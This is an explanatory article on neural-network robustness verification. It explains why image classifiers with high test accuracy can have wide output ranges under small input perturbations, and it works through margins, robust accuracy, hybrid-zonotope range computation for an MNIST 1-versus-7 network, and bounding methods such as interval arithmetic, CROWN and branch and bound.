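# Why high test accuracy can hide a wide spread of outputs under small input perturbations in image classifiers

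## What test accuracy and output range each measure

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "ship". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic until the network labels a large set of example pictures correctly. Developers then run the classifier on pictures they kept out of training. The share it labels correctly is its test accuracy, which is usually the first number people quote.

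The output range around a picture measures how far a classifier's output moves when the picture changes slightly, through sensor noise, a shift in the light or deliberate tampering. Test accuracy does not measure this, so a classifier can have very high test accuracy and very wide output ranges. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in limits on their sensitivity, traces the study of such changes to two groups. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could get a malicious input past a trained classifier by altering it. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples.

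### From pixels to scores

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes), has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The values range from 0 to 255, or from 0 to 1 after division by 255. The image is therefore a point $x$ in a 3,072-dimensional space, and a slightly altered image is a nearby point.

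The ISO/IEC standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) describes a classifier as a function that takes the pixel intensities, computes a probability for each class and returns the label with the highest probability. To get these probabilities, the network first computes a score for each class, often called a logit, and a fixed formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities.

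Stanford CS231n (2025), a lecture course, illustrates scoring with a toy image of four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. To score the class "dog", the classifier multiplies these values by the weights 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, sums the products and adds a constant of 3.2, which gives 437.9. Other weights give −96.8 for "cat" and a little over 60 for "ship", so the classifier predicts "dog". A real network has many layers between the pixels and the scores, but it also produces one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

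Write $f_k(x)$ for the score of class $k$ at image $x$. The margin is the score of the true class $y$ minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x).$$

The prediction is correct when the margin is positive. The toy dog has a margin of more than 370. The decision boundary is the set of images whose two highest scores tie. Scores change continuously as the image changes, but the prediction switches abruptly from one class to another at the boundary.

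With only two classes, a single output $g(x)$ is enough, and its sign decides the class. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) trained a network to output values near +1 for a handwritten 1 and near −1 for a handwritten 7. If the label $y$ is +1 or −1, the margin is $y\,g(x)$.

### Test accuracy, and the range around one image

For $N$ test images $x_1, \dots, x_N$, test accuracy is

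$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of images with } m(x_i) > 0}{N}.$$

Test accuracy does not depend on the size of the margin, so an image with a margin of 0.001 counts as much as an image with a margin of 370. It also does not depend on the classifier's outputs for inputs outside the test set, including inputs that differ from a test image by one grey level in one pixel.

To bring those neighbours in, one first has to say which of them count. The perturbation set $B_\varepsilon(x)$ contains all inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and the literature mostly uses two distances. The first, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ set of size $\varepsilon$ lets every value move by up to $\varepsilon$ at once. The second, written ℓ2, is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squares. *Should We Pay This Much for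 Robustness?* (2026) gives the ℓ2 set as its common example for images:

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_2 \le \varepsilon\}.$$

Certain perturbation sizes have become customary. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, used an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 and an ℓ2 size of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an ℓ∞ size of 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

Neither of the two CIFAR-10 sets contains the other. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Shifting a single value by 0.5 just fits within the ℓ2 limit but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. A result for one distance therefore does not carry over to the other at these sizes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, includes the distance in its definition of an adversarial example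 and notes that many points in such a set may not be natural images.

A perturbation set does not have to be a ball. ISO/IEC gives the example of all rotations of a car photograph by up to 5 degrees. *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models* (Kopetzki and Günnemann, 2020) uses sets in which the pixels change together, as they do when the light changes.

With the set fixed, the output range of a score is the interval from its lowest to its highest value over that set:

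$$R_k(x,\varepsilon) = \Big[\min_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} f_k(x'),\ \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} f_k(x')\Big].$$

In the toy dog example, let each of the four pixels change by up to 8 grey levels. The dog score falls most when every pixel with a positive weight decreases by 8, which lowers it by 8 × (1.5 + 1.3 + 2.1) = 39.2. Increasing those pixels by 8 raises the score by the same amount, so the output range is [398.7, 477.1]. No other score exceeds 67, so the classifier still labels every image in the set as a dog.

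No such shortcut exists for a network with many layers, and finding the lowest and highest outputs over the input set is a hard optimisation problem. But these networks are continuous functions, so some input in the set produces each value between those two. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) relies on this property. If a single output can reach both +1 and −1 over the set, some input in the set lies exactly on the boundary.

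With several classes, the ranges of the separate scores do not settle whether the prediction can change, because the scores move together. Suppose that over some set the true class scores $5 + t$ and its only rival $4 + t$, with $t$ anywhere between −2 and 2. The ranges are [3, 7] and [2, 6], and they overlap heavily, yet the true class always leads by 1. What settles the matter is the worst-case margin, the smallest margin over the set:

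$$m_\varepsilon(x) = \min_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} m(x').$$

If the smallest value of true-class score minus wrong-class score over the set is positive, every input gets the true class, and if it is negative, at least one does not. Sign conventions differ between papers. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) subtract the true-class score from the wrong-class score, so a negative number is the good outcome.

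Robust accuracy carries this back to the whole test set. It is the share of test images with a positive worst-case margin, that is, the share that the classifier gets right and keeps right throughout the perturbation set. An image that the classifier gets wrong to begin with counts against it here too, however stable the wrong answer is. As Brau and colleagues note, robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0$ is just standard accuracy. As $\varepsilon$ grows it can only fall or stay level, since a larger set contains the smaller one. The accuracy gap is the difference:

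$$\text{accuracy gap} = \text{test accuracy} - \text{robust accuracy at } \varepsilon.$$

The gap between test accuracy and robust accuracy can be nearly as large as test accuracy itself. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network with a test accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at an ℓ∞ size of 8/255. For practically every photograph the network classified correctly, there was an altered copy within that distance that it misclassified. They measured robust accuracy by running attacks, which are programs that search for such copies. An attack can miss a copy that exists, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, which cannot be lower than the 0% measured here.

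### Two classifiers with identical test results

Two classifiers can have the same test accuracy but different output ranges under small perturbations, even when each input is a single number. Suppose the test set contains only $x = 1$, labeled +1, and $x = -1$, labeled −1. The first classifier outputs $g(x) = x$, a line of slope 1. The second passes through the same two points with a slope of 20. Its output is $1 + 20(x - 1)$ near $x = 1$ and $-1 + 20(x + 1)$ near $x = -1$, and any continuous curve may join the two pieces.

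Both classifiers output exactly +1 at the first test input and exactly −1 at the second. They therefore have the same accuracy, and no one could tell them apart even from their raw test outputs.

If the input moves by up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$ around $x = 1$, the first classifier's output changes by up to 0.1 and the second's by up to 20 × 0.1 = 2.

| | Slope 1 | Slope 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Output at x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
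| Test accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Output range at x = 1, ε = 0.1 | [0.9, 1.1] | [−1, 3] |
| Worst-case margin | 0.9 | −1 |
| Robust accuracy | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy gap | 0 points | 100 points |

The second classifier's output reaches zero at $x = 0.95$, and it gives the wrong class between 0.9 and 0.95. The same happens in mirror image around $x = -1$, so its robust accuracy is zero. A bigger test set would not necessarily reveal these errors. A thousand more test inputs between 0.96 and 1.04 would all be classified correctly, because the steep classifier's output stays between 0.2 and 1.8 there. Test accuracy would fall only if the test set included an input from a misclassified range.

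### A wide range and a changed class

The steep classifier's output range at $x = 1$ for $\varepsilon = 0.04$ is also [0.2, 1.8]. This is twenty times as wide as the gentle classifier's range of [0.96, 1.04], yet every output in it gives the correct class. The width of a range alone doesn't show whether the class changes. For example, the range [−0.1, 0.1] is narrow but crosses the decision boundary.

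*Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports such a case for a real digit classifier with ten scores. The perturbation set let the pixels in a 5-by-10 block vary within limits. Over that set, the score for the digit 5 stayed within [9.62, 13.4], an interval nearly four units wide, while no other score could exceed 5.71. The worst-case margin is therefore at least 3.91, so the prediction is always 5. On two other images, altering pixels changed the prediction from 0 to 8 and from 1 to 2.

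Ruan and colleagues call a network "safe" on a set of inputs if its predicted class does not change there, and "more robust" than another network if its output range is narrower. A more robust network can therefore still be unsafe. For example, if the sign of the output determines the class, a network whose output runs from −0.1 to 0.1 is more robust than one whose output runs from 3 to 9, even though only the first changes its predicted class.

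It also matters whether the range is one of scores or of probabilities. Softmax gives class $k$ the probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}},$$

which for two classes depends only on the margin: the true class gets $p = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$. This curve is steepest at the boundary and almost flat far away from it. A margin that falls from 12 to 6 has lost half its size, but the probability only goes from 0.99999 to 0.998. A margin that falls from 0.5 to −0.5 has moved a sixth as far. The probability drops from 0.62 to 0.38, and the class changes.

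The digit 5 behaves the same way. When the ten score intervals are put through softmax, the probability of a 5 is still about 0.96 in the least favourable combination and 0.9999 in the most favourable. This calculation is cautious because the scores may never reach those extremes together. Tighter calculations need bounds on softmax itself, which *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derives.

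With many classes, however, the top class's probability can vary widely without the predicted class changing. The top class always has a probability of at least one half when there are only two classes, but among a thousand it can win with far less if the rest is spread thinly over the others. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) altered ImageNet photographs by at most 2/255 per pixel value to lower a standard network's probability for the true class while keeping its predicted label the same. Accuracy therefore could not change, but the calibration error, the average mismatch between the probability a classifier attaches to its predictions and the share of them that are right, rose from 3.70% to 47.23%. Emde and colleagues therefore treat "the class does not change" and "the probability stays within these limits"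 as two guarantees that need separate proofs.

Most published guarantees cover the label but not the probability. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) criticize this gap in medical imaging, where a doctor may act on the probability as much as on the label. They use the slope of the probability at the unaltered image to estimate how far the probability can drift. This is an approximation, not a proof, because the slope may be steeper a short distance away. In their main tests, on images like those used to set the limits, the limits on calibration error held in 90% to 99% of the groups into which they had sorted the predictions.

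A draft further part of the ISO/IEC standard defines stability as invariant output under "specified perturbations". The perturbations have to be specified because the output range depends on them. Anyone who reports an output range also has to state which output it bounds (a score, a margin or a probability), over which set of inputs, and whether it crosses the decision boundary. For the steep classifier at $x = 1$, the output range is 0.2 to 1.8 when $\varepsilon = 0.04$ and −1 to 3 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and only the second range includes a wrong answer.

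## A 99.5% accurate digit classifier and its exact output range

The classifier with a slope of 20 is an invented example, but trained networks can also combine high accuracy with a wide output range. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. The network was small enough for them to compute its output range exactly.

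### The network and its test results

The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels. The network passes the pixel values through two layers of five units each and produces a single output. Ortiz and colleagues trained it on 13,007 images to output +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 7, so the boundary between the classes is zero. The network has 3,961 adjustable parameters, nearly all of them in the first layer.

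On 2,163 test images the network was 99.5% accurate. Only 10 or 11 errors would round to that figure.

The network's outputs for test images of a 1 span nearly the whole interval from −1 to +1, and so do its outputs for 7s. At least one handwritten 1 therefore gets almost the output that the network should give a 7. Accuracy can still be high because very few images determine the ends of each range. A single unusual 1 with an output near −1 extends the range for 1s to include outputs expected for 7s, but it lowers accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points.

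### A box around the average digit

Ortiz and colleagues then looked at inputs outside the test set. For each digit they averaged all the images, from training and test sets together, to get a mean image $\mu$. They also computed the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each pixel $i$, which measures how much that pixel varies from one image to another. The perturbation set is a box around the mean image:

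$$B_\alpha = \{x : |x_i - \mu_i| \le \alpha\sigma_i \text{ for every pixel } i\}.$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the box. A pixel can change more if it varies more between images of the digit, so a pixel that is blank in all of them cannot change at all. This differs from the ℓ∞ set, in which every pixel has the same limit.

They computed the lowest and highest output over the box for increasing values of $\alpha$. An $\alpha$ of about 0.3 was enough for the output to reach the wrong class.

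A change of 0.3 standard deviations per pixel is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no pixel can have a standard deviation above 0.5, so at $\alpha = 0.3$ no pixel changes by more than 0.15, or about 38 of 255 grey levels. The total change is also small compared with the differences between real images. The root-mean-square distance of the real images from their mean is $\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$, and the largest change the box allows is only 0.3 times that distance.

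Ortiz and colleagues also show randomly sampled images from the box around the mean 7, and at $\alpha = 0.3$ people can still recognise them as 7s. But random sampling would be very unlikely to hit the inputs with the lowest and highest outputs, so the samples do not show what a misclassified input looks like. Such an input probably still resembles a 7, because no pixel differs from the mean 7 by more than 0.15.

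Many inputs in the box are unlike anything a person would write. The mean image is a blur of thousands of digits, and the box lets each pixel vary independently, whereas in handwriting a whole stroke shifts at once. Some inputs are not valid images, because the box allows negative pixel values. For example, a pixel that is 1 in 4% of the images of a digit and 0 in the rest has a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of about 0.196, so at $\alpha = 0.3$ it can take any value from −0.019 to 0.099. Excluding invalid inputs could narrow the output range but not widen it, so the network might then need an $\alpha$ somewhat above 0.3 to reach the wrong class.

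### How to compute the range exactly

Each of the ten units computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. A unit is "on" when it returns a positive number and "off" when it returns zero. As long as the same units stay on, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is a linear function of the pixels.

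A network with one input and two ReLUs is small enough to work through by hand. Let

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x - 0.5), \quad g(x) = 1 - 3h_1 + 4h_2,$$

and let $x$ vary from −1 to 1. Two units have four on/off patterns:

| Units that are on | Inputs with this pattern | Output | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_1$ only | 0 to 0.5 | 1 − 3x | −0.5 | 1 |
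| Both | 0.5 to 1 | x − 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| $h_2$ only | None | – | – | – |

The exact output range is [−0.5, 1]. Evaluating the network only at the middle and the two ends of the input interval gives 1, 1 and 0 and misses the lowest output, −0.5, at $x = 0.5$. The pattern in the last row cannot occur, because any $x$ above 0.5 is also above 0.

The digit classifier has ten ReLUs, so it has at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ patterns. The inputs with a given pattern form a region with flat sides. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear function under linear constraints, finds the lowest and highest output in each region. The lowest output across all regions is the exact minimum over the box, and the highest is the exact maximum.

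In practice a solver handles all the patterns in a single problem, called a mixed-integer linear program because some of its variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give a compact way to write a ReLU for such a solver. Suppose the unit's input $v$ always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. Let $h$ be its output, and let $a$ be a binary variable, which can only be 0 or 1. The constraints are

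$$h \ge v, \quad h \ge 0, \quad h \le u\,a, \quad h \le v - l(1 - a).$$

If $a = 0$, the third constraint gives $h \le 0$. Since $h \ge 0$ as well, $h = 0$, and $h \ge v$ then requires $v \le 0$. If $a = 1$, the fourth constraint becomes $h \le v$. Since $h \ge v$ as well, $h = v$, and $h \ge 0$ then requires $v \ge 0$. The constraints therefore admit exactly the two segments of the ReLU graph. A unit whose input cannot change sign over the box needs no binary variable, because it stays on one segment.

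The solver can rule out groups of patterns without examining each one, and many patterns are impossible. Ortiz and colleagues studied two other networks and found that only 829 of the roughly 1.1 trillion patterns could occur in one with 40 ReLUs, and only 32 of the 4,096 patterns in one with 12 ReLUs. But those networks have only two inputs. The digit classifier has 784, which gives its units more room to switch on and off independently, so a larger share of its 1,024 patterns may be possible.

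### The network as a hybrid zonotope

The title of *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) refers to a geometric version of the same encoding. The paper describes a zonotope as the set of points reached by starting at a centre and moving along each of a list of directions, called generators, by between −1 and 1 times its length. The box around a mean digit is a zonotope with 784 generators, one per pixel, each of length $\alpha\sigma_i$.

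A zonotope is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The graph of a ReLU bends, so no zonotope can match it exactly. A hybrid zonotope adds linear equations that link the movements along different generators, and binary generators, along which only the movements −1 and +1 are possible. *zonoLAB* (Koeln, Bird and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as a union of convex pieces with flat sides. With $n_b$ binary generators, there can be up to $2^{n_b}$ pieces.

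Ortiz and colleagues build the ReLU graph from three copies of one parallelogram. The unit's input lies between $-a$ and $a$, where $a$ is now a fixed limit, not the binary variable used earlier. The upper copy has corners at $(-a, 0)$, $(0, 0)$, $(a, a)$ and $(0, a)$, so its two lower edges are exactly the two segments of the ReLU graph. The second copy touches it from below along the flat segment, and the third touches it from below along the sloping segment. A binary generator selects one of these two lower copies, and the selected copy's intersection with the upper copy is a single segment of the graph.

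Joining the units layer by layer gives a set of pairs, each an input and the network's output for it. Each ReLU adds four ordinary generators, one binary generator and three equations. With the pixel box included, the digit classifier becomes a hybrid zonotope with 824 ordinary generators, 10 binary generators and 30 equations.

The representation is exact only if $a$ is large enough. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) repeats this condition. If some unit could receive an input larger than $a$, the representation would leave out the corresponding outputs, and the computed range could be too narrow. If the set of inputs is bounded, the values inside the network are bounded too, so a large enough $a$ always exists.

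Finding the lowest and highest output of the hybrid zonotope again requires solving a mixed-integer linear program with one binary variable per ReLU. The constraints of Tjeng and colleagues would give the same range, since it depends only on the network and the box. Ortiz and colleagues see the advantage of their version as being able to reuse the set that represents the network with boxes of many sizes.

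Zhang and Xu (2022) developed a similar approach at about the same time in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*. According to Ortiz and colleagues, the complexity of that approach grows exponentially with the size of the network, while the complexity of their own grows linearly. The linear growth is in the number of binary variables, and the number of possible patterns still doubles with every unit. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) notes that hybrid zonotopes work only on small networks for now.

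### Why the range grows with the box

Before computing the ranges, Ortiz and colleagues expected the network to classify the mean image correctly because it is accurate. They also expected the output range to grow with $\alpha$ because the network had misclassified some test images. Neither inference is sound as stated, but the computed ranges do not depend on them.

The mean image is not in the test set, so test accuracy cannot guarantee how the network will classify it. Running the network on the image shows which class it assigns.

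The range cannot shrink as $\alpha$ increases, whether or not the test set contains errors, because every larger box contains the smaller ones.

The network with two ReLUs behaves this way. Suppose its test inputs are −0.5, 0 and 0.1, all of which belong to the positive class. The outputs are 1, 1 and 0.7, so its test accuracy is 100%. Even so, its output range over the interval from $-r$ to $r$ is $[1 - 3r, 1]$ for $r$ up to 0.5, which includes outputs for the wrong class once $r$ exceeds one third. Beyond $r = 0.5$, the range stays at [−0.5, 1].

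A misclassified test image guarantees that the output range crosses the boundary only if the image lies inside the box, which requires all 784 of its pixels to be within $\alpha$ standard deviations of the mean. At $\alpha = 0.3$, few if any handwritten digits are likely to meet this condition, and the misclassified ones are presumably among the least typical. The 10 or 11 test errors therefore do not explain why the output reaches the wrong class at this $\alpha$.

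Because the boxes are nested, the range never shrinks as $\alpha$ increases, but it could still exclude zero even at $\alpha = 1$. Finding that this network crosses the boundary at about $\alpha = 0.3$ therefore required computing the range.

### Three spreads that are easy to confuse

Ortiz and colleagues introduce the computed ranges as a more rigorous way to explore the wide spread they saw in the test outputs. But the two results concern different inputs, and neither gives the network's robust accuracy.

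The spread across test images measures how outputs differ between pieces of handwriting. One person's 1 is a plain vertical stroke, and another's slants and has a long flag at the top. If these two images get outputs of 0.99 and −0.9, the network handles some styles badly. As with the steep and gentle classifiers in the previous section, we can't tell from the test outputs how the output changes when a given image changes slightly.

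The output range over a box around a class mean covers altered inputs, but the only starting point for each digit is an average image that nobody wrote. The mean could be closer to the decision boundary than most real images of the digit, or farther away. We therefore can't use an $\alpha$ of 0.3 for the mean 7 to determine how much a particular handwritten 7 can change before the classifier mislabels it.

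Robust accuracy depends on the classifier's output range over a box around each test image. Ortiz and colleagues did not compute these ranges, although their method allows it. This would take one optimisation for each of the 2,163 test images, to find the lowest output for an image of a 1 and the highest for an image of a 7.

Tjeng and colleagues did this for classifiers of all ten MNIST digits. They let every pixel change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and, unlike Ortiz and colleagues, excluded inputs with impossible pixel values. For every test image, they found either an altered copy that a network with 4,804 ReLUs misclassified or a proof that no such copy exists. The network's test accuracy was 98.11%. Its robust accuracy, the share of images it classified correctly under every allowed change, was 95.62%, which leaves an accuracy gap of about 2.5 percentage points. A smaller network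 with 400 ReLUs had a test accuracy of 95.98% and a robust accuracy of 90.26%, a gap of 5.7 points.

These gaps are narrow because the developers trained both networks to resist such changes. Ortiz and colleagues mention no such training for the network for 1s and 7s, so we cannot infer from these gaps how it would perform on the same test.

Even with one box per image, the result depends on which pixels can vary and over what range. In *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu (2025) built a separate box for each of 1,000 MNIST images. In their mildest test, every pixel with brightness of at least 245 out of 255 could take any value from 0 to 2.55, and the other pixels stayed fixed. For the smaller of two networks, they proved that 86.2% of the images kept the correct class throughout the box. When they included all pixels with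 brightness of at least 200 and allowed values up to 12.75, the share fell to 69.2%.

These boxes turn the brightest parts of a stroke almost black, so an image with any such pixels lies outside its own box. The percentages measure resistance to losing parts of the digit, not robust accuracy under small changes. They are also minimum figures, because the method computes an outer bound, an interval that may be wider than the true range. It gives the exact range only when the user turns off both of its simplifications.

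### A wide range with a fixed class

The previous section described an image of a 5 whose score can vary from 9.62 to 13.4 without the class changing. Dutta, Jha and colleagues computed that range in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*.

The network has 784 inputs, three layers with 200, 100 and 50 ReLUs, and ten outputs. The perturbation set starts from an actual image, so the output range is the kind that robust accuracy requires, though for only one image. The test is also mild, because only 50 of the 784 pixels can change, all in the top left corner, where a digit has little or no ink.

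Their program, SHERLOCK, uses the same kind of binary variables but doesn't give the whole problem to the solver at once. To find the highest value of a score, it starts from an input in the set and changes it step by step to raise the score, until no further step helps. It then uses the solver to check whether any input in the set gives a score at least 0.001 higher. If one does, the search continues from that input. Otherwise, the true maximum is less than 0.001 above the best value found. The search for the lowest value works the same way in the opposite direction.

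Among the other digits, 3 came closest to the digit 5's score, ranging between 3.365 and 5.71, followed by 9, between 3.39 and 5.3. The scores for 1, 2 and 4 stayed at 0.

The score for the 5 varies by nearly four units, but this width can't be compared directly with the one-unit drop that takes an output from its target of +1 to the boundary in the network of Ortiz and colleagues. The scale of the scores is arbitrary, since multiplying all ten by 10 would make every interval ten times as wide and leave every prediction the same.

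Dutta and colleagues state more generally that a digit is a possible prediction if and only if some combination of scores from the ten separate intervals gives that digit the highest score. Only the "only if" part is correct. A digit with no such combination, like every rival of the 5, can never be predicted, but a digit that has one may never be predicted either, because the network may never produce those scores together. The earlier example with scores of $5 + t$ and $4 + t$ is such a case. Settling these cases requires minimising the difference between the two scores directly, which the same binary encoding allows.

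Dutta and colleagues needed only the step-by-step search to show that the same network changes its prediction on other images, such as the 0 that became an 8, because a single misclassified input proves that the class can change. They also needed the solver to prove that the 5 is safe, because that proof has to cover every input in the set.

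## Bounding the output range of larger classifiers

The exact method used for the digit classifier is hard to extend to larger networks. The number of possible on/off patterns doubles with every ReLU, and an image classifier can have tens of thousands of ReLUs. Solvers skip most patterns in practice, but no known method is fast for every network.

A verifier is a program for proving that a prediction is stable over a perturbation set. It is complete if it always either proves stability or finds a counterexample. Katz and colleagues proved that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues recount. Checking a proposed counterexample only requires running the network on it, but every known complete verifier can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

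This result concerns the worst case, and many networks are easier to analyze. For a network with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues determined whether a small perturbation could change the classification of each MNIST test image. When Kopetzki and Günnemann call exact methods infeasible even for tiny networks, they mean methods that compute the whole set of score combinations a network can produce, which is a larger task than finding the lowest and highest value of one score.

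When computing the exact output range takes too long, we can still calculate outer and inner bounds on it. The outer bound is guaranteed to contain the whole range but may be too wide, while the inner bound spans only the outputs a search has found and may be too narrow. The prediction is stable if the outer bound on the margin stays above zero, and unstable if the search finds a negative margin. If neither happens, we don't know whether the prediction is stable.

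### Interval arithmetic on a small network

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs shows how an outer bound can go wrong:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + 0.5.$$

The sign of the output determines the class. Both inputs vary from 0.5 to 1.5, which is the ℓ∞ set of size 0.5 around (1, 1). At that centre, the output is 2 − 0 + 0.5 = 2.5.

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in the calculation with an interval:

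1. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies in [1, 3], and the ReLU leaves this interval unchanged.
2. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies in [−1, 1], and the ReLU turns this interval into [0, 1].
3. The lowest output is at least 1 − 2 × 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the highest is at most 3 − 0 + 0.5 = 3.5.

The interval [−0.5, 3.5] includes negative outputs, so it doesn't rule out a change of class, even though the class can't change. The sum falls to 1 only when both inputs are 0.5, and the difference reaches 1 only when $x_1$ is 1.5 and $x_2$ is 0.5. No input meets both conditions, because $x_1$ would have to be 0.5 and 1.5 at once. Interval arithmetic does not track this dependence between the two units, so it combines values that never occur together.

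We can find the exact range by treating the two on/off patterns separately. When $x_1 \le x_2$, the output is $x_1 + x_2 + 0.5$, which runs from 1.5 to 3.5. When $x_1 \ge x_2$, it is $-x_1 + 3x_2 + 0.5$, which runs from 0.5 to 3.5. The exact range is therefore [0.5, 3.5].

The corner (1.5, 0.5) gives an output of 0.5, the true minimum, and the corner (1.5, 1.5) gives the true maximum. But checking only the corners is unreliable, because the network with one input in the previous section had its lowest output in the middle of the interval. A box around an MNIST image also has up to $2^{784}$ corners, which is too many to check.

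The lost dependence accumulates from layer to layer. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) works through a network with two hidden layers of two units each. Interval arithmetic gives an output range of [−56, 32], while the exact range is about [−33, 18.9].

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps some of the dependence by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. Suppose a unit's input $v$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. The unit's output $h$ then satisfies

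$$\alpha v \;\le\; h \;\le\; \frac{u(v - l)}{u - l}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph. A unit whose input cannot change sign needs no approximation.

CROWN, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, starts at the output and works back to the inputs, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines. The sign of the unit's weight determines which line to use. In the example, the sum is always positive, so its ReLU equals $x_1 + x_2$ exactly. The ReLU of the difference has a weight of −2, so a lower bound on $y$ requires its upper line. With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, that line is $(x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$, which gives

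$$y \ge x_1 + x_2 - (x_1 - x_2 + 1) + 0.5 = 2x_2 - 0.5.$$

The terms in $x_1$ cancel, which they do not in interval arithmetic. The lowest value of $2x_2 - 0.5$ over the box is 0.5, the true minimum, so linear relaxation proves that the class cannot change.

The upper bound uses the other line and depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$, the output is at most $x_1 + x_2 + 0.5$, so at most 3.5, and this bound is exact. With $\alpha = 1$, the bound rises to 4.5. A successor called α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest bounds.

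Linear relaxation is usually not exact in deeper networks. The lines depend on $l$ and $u$, which in later layers are outer bounds that may be too wide. For the network with two hidden layers, CROWN gives [−42, 24.3], which is narrower than the interval arithmetic result but still extends well beyond the exact range. Semidefinite programming, which also tracks products of the units' values, can give tighter bounds than linear methods, but Maleki and Adibi note that the computation it requires makes it hard to use on deep networks.

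### Branch and bound

If an outer bound is too wide to settle the question, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts and bounds each one separately. The verifier can split the range of an input, or split a ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases. It stops when it has proved every part safe or found a counterexample.

In the example, one split of the ReLU for the difference yields the two linear cases above and hence the exact range. Splitting $x_1$ also rescues interval arithmetic:

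| Range of $x_1$ | Lower bound on the output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 0.25 |

The part from 1 to 1.5 has a lower bound of zero, but the proof needs a positive bound, so the verifier splits it again. The three remaining parts all have positive lower bounds, so the class is stable. The lowest of these bounds is 0.25, which is below the true minimum of 0.5, but proving stability doesn't require the exact minimum.

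In a large network, each round of splitting can double the number of parts. β-CROWN, another successor, includes the ReLU splits in the backward calculation, so a graphics processor can bound many parts at once. Even so, some problems are still undecided at the time limit.

Marzari and colleagues ran a program that combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN on two image benchmarks from the 2022 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The first was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 45,000 units. With a limit of 300 seconds per case, the program proved 69 of 72 cases safe, found a counterexample in one and left two undecided. The perturbations in this benchmark are unusually simple, since only 16 numbers vary, and these control uneven brightness across the picture. The second was a network with 17 convolutional layers for TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. The program proved 15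 of 24 cases safe, found counterexamples in three and left six undecided after 200 seconds each.

### Lipschitz certificates

If a function has the Lipschitz constant $L$, moving its input by a distance $\varepsilon$ changes its output by at most $L\varepsilon$. Unlike the bounds above, this constant applies around every image, so developers have to compute it only once.

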